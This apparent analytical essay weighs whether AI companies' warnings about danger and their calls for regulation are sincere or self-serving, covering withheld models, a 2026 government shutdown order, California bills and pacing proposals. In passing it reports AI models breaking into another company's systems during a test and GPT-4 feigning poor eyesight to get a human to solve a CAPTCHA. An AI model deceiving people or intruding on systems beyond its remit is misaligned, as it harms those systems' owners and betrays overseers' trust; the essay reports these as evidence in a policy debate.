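The critics Vinsel described usually had nothing to sell. Later writers applied his idea to AI companies, and Vinsel discussed fears of AI catastrophe on a podcast, Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. In an April 2026 BBC article, "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", the linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She also thinks the warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Distraction could benefit a company even if the warnings impressed no customers, so this second claim needs separate evidence, such as a fall in coverage of those harms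 when coverage of extinction rises.

Richard Seymour made the fullest case in September, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He was responding to Coxon's resignation and to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Seymour does not doubt that both men believe what they say, but he argues that their fear still helps the industry by giving it a reason to build. If the technology is that dangerous, the reasoning goes, conscientious people should develop it before someone worse does, and they will need a lot of money. Serazio, writing in October, also allowed that the warnings could be sincere. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suggests that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so well that it now seems to believe it.

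All of these versions could be true without anyone lying, so proof that Amodei is frightened would not refute them. They depend on whether the warnings bring in business, which Seymour and Serazio do little to measure. Seymour relies more on the claim that the warnings exaggerate what the machines are. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that alarmists go from describing its behaviour as goal-directed to treating the goals as real causes.

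Seymour applies this to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he points out that OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions, and concludes that they did what the company had set them up to do. This is a reasonable objection to stories about rebellious machines, but the models still broke into another company's computers, so a warning about their abilities would not have been exaggerated in this case.

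OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 offers better evidence of embellishment. It describes how the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The article suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because people repeat such stories for free. The omission made the model seem more independent than it was, but it may have been careless rather than deliberate.

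### What experiments suggest about buyers

Psychologists have found that warnings can make things more attractive. In Brad Bushman and Angela Stack's *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), warning labels on violent television programmes increased people's interest in watching them, while labels that only described the content did not. One explanation is reactance, the tendency to want something more when someone seems to be restricting your freedom to have it.

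This result probably tells us little about companies buying software. Someone who picks a violent film chooses alone and risks an unpleasant evening. A bank that buys an AI model involves its lawyers and security staff, who may have to answer for any failure and are unlikely to approve a purchase out of defiance. The result may apply better to individuals trying a new chatbot and to journalists deciding what to write about. It also fits a withheld model better than an ordinary warning, because a company that withholds a model is telling people they can't have it.

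Research on candour supports the hypothesis somewhat better. The Straits Times column cites studies from the 1940s onward in which speakers were more persuasive when they admitted weaknesses in their own case, especially if the audience was educated or sceptical. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues had American soldiers listen to talks arguing that the war with Japan would be long. Soldiers who had expected a short war were more likely to change their minds if the talk also covered the arguments on the other side. Business customers are often educated and sceptical too. But the speakers in such studies admit weaknesses that the rest of their case can outweigh. An AI company can explain how it stops criminals from using its model, but it has no comparable answer to the possibility that the technology will kill everyone.

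*Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), by Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope, describes studies in which people saw advertisements for products such as cigarettes, some with warnings about side effects. A warning could make a product more appealing when people were going to use it much later or had seen the advertisement some time before. The researchers' explanation is that distance makes people think less about the side effects and more about the honesty of the message. A warning about AI might therefore appeal to an investor who is thinking about the next decade but put off a manager who has to install the software soon.

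### Two withheld models

The best-known cases of a company declaring a model too dangerous to release are OpenAI's GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated danger** | People could use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. | Attackers could use it to find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software. |
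| **Who had access at first** | The public got a version about a twelfth of the full size. | Selected organisations, among them Apple and Amazon, got it to secure their software. The public got nothing. |
| **When the public got the full model or a similar one** | After nearly nine months | After two months, with added safeguards |
| **What the company gave up** | Some goodwill among researchers, but no sales, because it had no commercial product | Two months of sales of its best model to most customers |
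| **Investment that followed** | $1 billion from Microsoft | A $65 billion funding round |

OpenAI described its decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model as an experiment in responsible publication. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had already trained their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Researchers at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's news stories 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the version released in August. So holding back the largest version probably protected people very little. OpenAI's wider worry about machine-written text turned out to be reasonable, but GPT-2 was too weak to justify most of it.

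Outsiders found more substance in the claims about Mythos. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Mythos Preview was also the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Two newer OpenAI models, tested with their safeguards off, later compromised the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The danger that Anthropic described in April was real, and other companies' models soon posed it too.

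Even so, one of Anthropic's most striking figures needs qualifying. The company reported that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The test used an imitation of the browser that lacked some of its defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that have since been fixed. Without those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic also published this lower figure, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out. Outsiders found many of the same flaws with much smaller models that anyone can download.

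Danny Katch is sure that the episode was marketing. He argues in *Capitalist Unrealism* that Anthropic turned the press attention around Mythos into the funding round and then sold a similar model to businesses. The order of events fits his account, but investors had another reason to invest. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion by early April, before the company announced the restriction. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, after the publicity but also after OpenAI had created a company that could pay investors a return.

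Selected customers were already using Mythos, and the government institute had tested it, so a working model existed. Some sceptics suspect that it was not ready to sell, and the safeguards for a public version may not have been ready. That would be a commercial reason for the delay as well as a safety reason.

Publicity may have made up for the sales Anthropic lost by delaying the release. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a general release would have added a third to Anthropic's revenue, or $10 billion a year. Holding the model back for nine weeks would then have cost about $1.7 billion in sales. Investors were about to value the company at about $1 trillion, so publicity that raised its value by 0.2% would have offset the loss. Nobody could detect a gain that small, or an equal loss from customers who were frightened away. The restriction is weaker evidence of commitment than the lost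 revenue suggests, because Anthropic may have expected to gain more than it lost.

Amodei was also involved in both cases. He helped lead OpenAI's research in 2019 and co-wrote the paper that introduced GPT-2. Alexander describes him in those years as anxious to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Someone like that might well withhold two models seven years apart, but so might someone who had learned in 2019 that withholding a model makes it famous. Temperament explains the repetition more easily if Alexander is right that Amodei was resisting releases all along, including when doing so brought him no publicity.

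### What the warnings cost

In June 2026 the *Financial Times* counted words connected with risk, regulation and safety in the official statements, social media posts and articles that Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives had published that year. According to Digital Today, Anthropic used them about 5 times per 1,000 words and OpenAI 0.6 times. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and OpenAI 30 times. For "safeguard" the figures were 121 and 33, and for "vulnerability" 128 and 10.

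The count shows that the two companies presented themselves very differently in the first half of the year, but not whether Anthropic was more worried or gained from sounding worried. Some of the words also describe Anthropic's product, since a company that sells a model for finding vulnerabilities will often write "vulnerability".

The count appeared while Anthropic's newest models were offline. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had released Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, to the public three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts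 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, listed these terms in a letter quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

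LeCun wrote that Amodei was reaping what he had sown with his "ridiculous fearmongering". Years of warnings, and two months of talk about Mythos in particular, plausibly made officials quicker to act. But the order seems to have had a more specific trigger. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the Commerce Department that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had seen only one such technique, and that this revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* cites a Semafor report that the White House also feared that an entity linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never mentioned this to it.

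LeCun's view that Anthropic had warned too much conflicts with the explanation given by David Sacks, who had overseen the administration's AI policy. According to Digital Today, Sacks argued that the government acted reluctantly because Anthropic had played down its partners' reports of ways round the safeguards.

OpenAI's experience also suggests that the warnings were not the main cause of Anthropic's trouble. OpenAI used the language of risk about an eighth as often as Anthropic, yet in the same month the government asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and it did. Both companies had built models that could help hackers. Anthropic was treated more harshly, but it was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February.

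Even if the warnings did contribute, the loss is little evidence of why Anthropic issued them, because the company could hardly have foreseen an order without precedent. Amodei's calls for a slowdown that autumn came after the order, when the company could foresee something similar. They are therefore better evidence that he would warn of danger even when doing so could hurt the company, although he also knew by then that the government had backed down quickly.

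Anthropic knowingly accepted some smaller commercial disadvantages. When it launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attempts to get round the safeguards, a change that it says has real downsides with customers. Many users also complained that the safeguards blocked too much. A company can publish a warning without making its product less convenient, so these restrictions are more informative about Anthropic's sincerity than the warnings that came with them.

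### Would it be a sensible tactic?

Alexander argues that if the supposed corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb", and the argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to advertising. Companies normally reassure buyers, and the public already dislikes AI. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop. A chief executive who wanted only to seem powerful could announce that his model had cured a disease or proved a theorem. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek convinced investors of its abilities with a cheap and capable model, without having to warn that the model might end the world. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

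Companies do adopt foolish tactics, and advertising through warnings of danger may look foolish only to people outside the intended audience. Olson's examples include Altman, who as a young founder told a reporter about the privacy risks of his own product. In April 2026, Altman mocked Anthropic for its surprising marketing strategy, which he compared to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them. Because Anthropic is a competitor, his remark is weak evidence that the strategy existed, and it is unclear whether he thought it would work.

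The companies' paid advertising is more revealing. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of enterprise, empowerment and efficiency. In his examples, AI organises a book club, helps with a child's fan letter and writes a eulogy. The companies seem to think that reassuring ordinary customers sells better than frightening them. This counts against the idea that warnings of danger work as advertising to consumers, but less so for investors, who don't choose shares based on consumer commercials.

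Mowshowitz says AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their employees from talking about doom, and argues that they would not do this if they were using doom as marketing. This is some evidence against a campaign to spread as much fear as possible. It is weaker evidence against a controlled campaign, because marketing departments rarely want employees to improvise. A company might want its chief executive to call the technology dangerous but not want a researcher to add that the company is handling it badly.

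The journalist Garrison Lovely tested the hypothesis across the industry in December 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helped technology companies, most of their leaders would be spreading it. He found that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all spoken of the danger, but that among the leaders of the largest technology companies only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would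 do the world harm.

Lovely's survey refutes the claim that the technology industry as a whole promotes fear of extinction to sell AI. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that a few specialist companies do so, because the same tactic can benefit one firm and hurt another. In an invented example, a warning raises a company's AI sales by 10%, but public distrust costs it 2% of its total sales. A specialist with $30 billion in AI sales and no other business gains $3 billion and loses $0.6 billion. A conglomerate with the same AI sales and another $300 billion from shops, phones or advertising also gains $3 billion, but loses $6.6 billion. With these numbers, the specialist would warn and the conglomerate would reassure, which is the pattern Lovely found.

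Specialists also have more need to look exceptional. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held". He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors just as they seek money from the public. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that freely downloadable models were a little over four months behind the leading closed ones. A company in that position might welcome a reputation for building models too dangerous to release for free download.

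If that explains the warnings, specialists with similar needs should warn to a similar degree. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sold similar products, faced the same cheap competitors and were both preparing to sell shares, yet Anthropic used the language of risk about eight times as often. Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei both sounded more cheerful by 2024, when their companies were bigger and had more to sell. Anthropic may benefit more from warnings because it had already built its brand on caution, but its founders chose that brand before they had any customers, and the hypothesis does not explain why.

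## Whether calls for regulation serve the companies that make them

A company may benefit from frightening legislators if the resulting law burdens its competitors more than itself, even if it gains nothing by frightening its customers. Critics who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture usually have this benefit in mind.

### How a rule can favour the firms it restrains

After Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points to an answer in the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Established firms may welcome rules that raise their own costs if the rules raise newcomers' costs more.

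Fixed costs are the simplest way regulation can favour large companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion, but 40% for a start-up that takes in $50 million. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the smallest company covered pays 4%. Such an exemption therefore removes most of the large company's advantage, though a growing firm may still worry about crossing the threshold.

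A licence can keep newcomers out even when the fee is small, because existing holders keep selling while applicants wait. Officials may also depend on established firms for technical advice and come to share those firms' view of what makes a developer responsible.

Some rules apply to every company but are much harder on one kind of business. If the law required developers to be able to shut down their models, Anthropic could comply, because customers reach its models through services it can switch off. A company that lets anyone download its model can't recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Such a rule would hurt some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's cheapest competitors. It might also be a good rule, since a dangerous model is worse if nobody can recall it.

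The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how sincere and self-interested parties come to back the same rule. In 1983 he described the "bootleggers and Baptists" behind laws in the American South that banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the legal shops closed. They didn't need to argue for the laws publicly because the Baptists already did.

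In AI, one company or even one person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. A policy director might believe in a licensing bill and also speak up when it would burden a rival. A bootlegger's support for a law is a reason to read its details, though it doesn't show that the Baptists' case for the law is wrong. The details matter because bootleggers wanted liquor shops closed on Sundays but would have opposed a law that sent more police after illegal sellers.

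### Three tests

An outsider can check whether a proposed rule would bind the company proposing it, because a company that asks for limits only on others gives up nothing. This check can't rule out regulatory capture. A large company may accept a rule that hurts its rivals more, so the outsider also has to compare the burden on the company with the burden on its rivals.

She can also compare what the company's lobbyists ask for with what its executives say in public. A sincere company might accept a compromise in private, but it has little reason to start negotiations by asking for less than it calls for in public.

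The last test is whether the company still supports a rule when the rule is about to pass. A company risks almost nothing by praising regulation in general while no bill is likely to pass. Late support is most informative when the outcome is in doubt, because a company that opposes a bill but expects it to pass may endorse it just to get the credit.

### Two California bills

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. As the bill neared its final vote, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the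 bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill would cover any company doing business in the state, wherever its offices were. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

Anthropic had offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. Its main objection was that the state could punish companies for poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and the legislature cut back that power. On 21 August, the date of Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found parts of the bill concerning, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

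OpenAI did badly on the last test, since it had asked for regulation and then opposed the bill that was about to pass. A sincere supporter of regulation could share Kwon's preference for federal law, but no federal bill of similar strength was close to passing. Anthropic did somewhat better. Its letter was hesitant and came after the company had helped to weaken the bill, which a critic could call capture. But if laws like SB 1047 benefited large companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have wanted the bill too, since they could all have afforded to comply more easily than Anthropic, which was then much smaller.

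Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, a few days before the legislature's final vote. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED (2025). After the previous year's veto, it was unclear whether Newsom would sign, so the endorsement might have influenced his decision. He signed the bill later that month.

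OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August, urging him not to adopt rules that might push start-ups out of California. The letter did not name SB 53. AI News reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage". It also reports that the bill was aimed at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes the argument about start-ups a poor one against this bill, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

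SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to keep publishing a safety policy and reports on its models. Rivals that published less would have had to change more. A company would have endorsed the law whether it wanted to burden its largest competitors slightly or to have everyone adopt practices it thought were good, so the endorsement is only modest evidence of sincerity. It does count against the idea that Anthropic was trying to crush small firms.

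### Sacks and Clark

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made that accusation the following month. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its policy work, had published an essay that described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people must acknowledge and master their fear of (quoted in 404 Media). Sacks replied on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

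Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

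The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because most start-ups that buy access to Claude build products on top of it, and Anthropic could want many of those but very few that train competing models. The exemption is a better answer, because the start-ups Sacks said he was defending did not have to comply with SB 53's main requirements. Sacks could still object that differing state laws discourage investors, or that the exemptions might shrink later. He also had a stake in the outcome, since venture capitalists profit when start-ups face few rules.

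Regulatory capture also normally requires good relations with the regulators, and Anthropic's were bad and got worse with the shutdown order of June 2026. Sacks nevertheless repeated the charge in August, according to Fortune (2026). If Anthropic had been trying to win over the federal government by frightening it, the strategy was failing badly by then. That failure doesn't prove Anthropic had no such strategy, and the company could have been looking ahead to a different Congress.

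### The draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing legislators its own draft of a federal safety law. If the draft follows the framework Anthropic published in June, it would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. It would certainly cover Anthropic, as well as a newcomer that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. A company worried about competition would want the law to cover such a newcomer, but so would a company worried about safety, because the newcomer could build a dangerous model before it had any revenue.

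The draft fared worse when critics compared it with Anthropic's public statements. In June the company had said that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless Congress passed a strong federal law, but the draft would override some state laws, including California's. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the draft's other main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek the block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

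Whether this was a contradiction depends on whether the draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other leading companies had. But he judged it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, because Anthropic's draft gave officials almost no power to write new rules and a weaker emergency power to shut models down. Mowshowitz quotes Bullock at length in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* but draws a harsher conclusion. He thinks Anthropic's policy team put the company's business interests and political safety ahead of its stated purpose.

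Bullock suggested a more charitable explanation. Someone who takes the dangers seriously might still limit those powers for fear that a president would use them against a company he disliked. After the events of June, Anthropic had obvious reason to worry about that. But the draft would not have prevented a repeat. The June order rested on the government's export controls, which the draft left in place, according to Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying.

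*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's defence that Anthropic had taken the damage threshold from California law, that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that it would revise the language on state laws. This is a plausible account of how lobbyists work with a divided Congress, but it does not explain why a company that wanted strict rules would open with weaker terms than those of a bipartisan bill that had already been introduced.

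Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei took a stronger position. He wrote that federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with these points. The midterm elections had improved the prospects of a stricter law before Amodei wrote the essay. He may have been correcting a mistake by his lobbyists, responding to critics or adjusting to the election. The next text that Anthropic gives to legislators will be better evidence than the essay, especially if the company expects it to stay private.

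The same essay supported the three bills on chip exports, which fail the first test. They would restrict chipmakers and their suppliers, and slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei has argued for such controls on national security grounds, and may well be sincere. But we can infer little from his support for them about whether he would accept limits on his own company.

### Political money

Federal disclosure forms show how much a company spends on lobbying and which bills it lobbies on, but not what it asks for. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The company also spent at least $90,000 in California to promote policies favourable to data centres. The California spending is ordinary commercial lobbying. It is in slight tension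 with calls for slower AI development, though a company can want both more computing power and stricter rules about using it.

Donations to election groups reveal more because the groups take sides. One such group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It wants a single national AI framework instead of differing state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. Its largest donors include Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

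Brockman's donations seem inconsistent with the essay in which he and Altman wrote that people must stay in control of AI. He could reply that he wants one good federal law, which is also OpenAI's stated preference. But opposing the legislator who wrote a state law before any federal law exists leaves companies with fewer rules in the meantime. Brockman gave the money personally, so his donations are better evidence of what he wants than of what OpenAI wants, though he helps decide what OpenAI does.

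Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's story against AI companies in a 2023 essay, where he cast chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. His firm owns shares in many start-ups that regulation might burden, so the same suspicion applies to its donations.

Anthropic's donation matches its public position and is much harder to dismiss than a speech, so it is good evidence that the company wants regulation. It is weak evidence of why, because a company that hoped to write the rules for its industry would also pay to elect legislators who wanted rules.

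### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei made his most ambitious proposal on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed a three-part plan and said which parts Anthropic would carry out alone. Altman agreed within hours, in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces.

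| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Promised without conditions in September** | Outside evaluators with access like that of employees | The same |
| **Left to joint action** | Limits on the pace of progress, which companies in democracies would agree with government support; then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states | Shared industry standards. Altman welcomed federal rules but said companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition law. |
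| **Slowed or held back** | Delayed initial training of its next model from November to January; put further general releases of frontier models on hold | Paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks; kept its largest planned training run on hold; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| **Released from September to November** | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November | GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited group; GPT-6.2 Astra, in November |

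The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* describes OpenAI's pause and Altman's second post, in which he played down the need for an exemption. That position removes one excuse for doing nothing. But Altman also did not name a limit on the pace of progress that OpenAI would accept, so he had less to make conditional on an exemption.

Both companies kept releasing their best models and said they meant to moderate the pace of development, not stop it, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Amodei's essay likewise said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. The timing was convenient for Anthropic, though, because a company gives up least by holding back when its newest product has just reached customers. Anthropic released new models and sold its shares in November, and announced its hold on general releases on the last day of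 the month.

Anthropic's own trial rule is also weaker than the one its CEO wants in law. Amodei wants Congress to require a 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model can help improve the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

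That weekend Altman also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" given the concerns about safety. His finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports both statements. If OpenAI was unlikely to be ready in 2026 anyway, it gave up very little by ruling out a sale that year.

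Hassabis also endorsed a slower pace. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So at least one major competitor did not visibly slow down. Because of that, and because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Amodei had grounds for calling a six-week delay "very substantial."

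Critics on the left and right saw an advantage for Anthropic in the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and argued that the industry should not police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warned that the rules would stifle newcomers. The word "cartel" is apt in one respect, since Amodei wants an exemption from competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. A joint slowdown could save every participant billions of dollars in training costs and preserve the leader's position. It could also give researchers time to make the models safer, which is the reason Amodei gives.

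### Statements for two audiences

Critics also complain that the companies choose words that opposing audiences can each interpret as support. Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence made this complaint in June 2026, after Anthropic wrote in favour of having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Many news outlets reported this as a call for a pause. The campaigners pointed out that Anthropic had not called for one, and that when CNN asked Clark whether the company wanted a pause, he said, "We're going to keep building it." They argued that such messaging conveys concern to worried people and ambition to investors without committing the company to anything.

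A clear warning is believable partly because it puts some listeners off. If a warning is vague enough for each audience to interpret it as it likes, it puts nobody off and carries little information.

But people are also vague when they are unsure, and wanting the option of a pause is different from wanting a pause now. Clark also talked about losing control of AI in the same interview, which the campaigners left out of their account. The campaigners predicted that the companies' actions would hardly change. That was too pessimistic, because both companies had postponed training runs by the end of November, though both were still building more capable models. Amodei has also become clearer, and now says that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, which will disappoint anyone who took the June statement as a promise.

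### Would a sincere company make a conditional offer?

Amodei's defenders can reply that a sincere company in a race would offer to slow down only if others did. If it slowed alone, it would lose its influence to companies that cared less, and the world would be no safer.

A small model with invented payoffs shows why this reply is reasonable. Two companies each choose to slow down or race. For a company committed to safety, the outcome is worth 4 if both slow down, 1 if both race, 3 if it races while the other slows, and 0 if it slows while the other races. It prefers to slow down only if it thinks the other company is more than 50% likely to do the same. An uncommitted company has the same payoffs except that racing alone is worth 5, so it races whatever it expects the other to do.

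Suppose one company would slow down if its rival did, another would keep racing, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will slow down. Both will race, so an observer can't tell them apart by their behavior. Both will also say that they would slow down if others did. The first company means it, while the second hopes that its rival will believe the offer and leave it to race alone. Because the offer is not binding and either company would make it, it does not show that the company making it is sincere.

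But the two companies would want different kinds of inspection. Under an agreement with strict inspection, neither can cheat and each gets 4. With weak inspection, the uncommitted company can cheat and get 5, while the committed one risks getting 0. The committed company should therefore insist on strict inspection of everyone, including itself. The uncommitted company would push for weaker inspection, though it would accept strict inspection if the only alternative were a race. If inspection is strict enough, the public also has less need to know which kind of company it is dealing with.

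### Who chooses the inspectors

Amodei and Altman both began by promising to admit outside evaluators. The value of that promise depends on the evaluators' independence, and critics object that the companies want to choose their own auditors. Under the voluntary accord that Trump presented in late September, companies agreed to work with an independent evaluator, but no law sets out how they should pick one. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, as saying that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

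SecureBio's experience supports him. OpenAI agreed to give this nonprofit, which tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, five business days with Astra before the public release, but it got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and the evaluation contract is worth $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. Accenture therefore has a financial reason to evaluate Anthropic favorably. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go elsewhere if they didn't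 like the rating, and government certification of the agencies didn't solve the problem.

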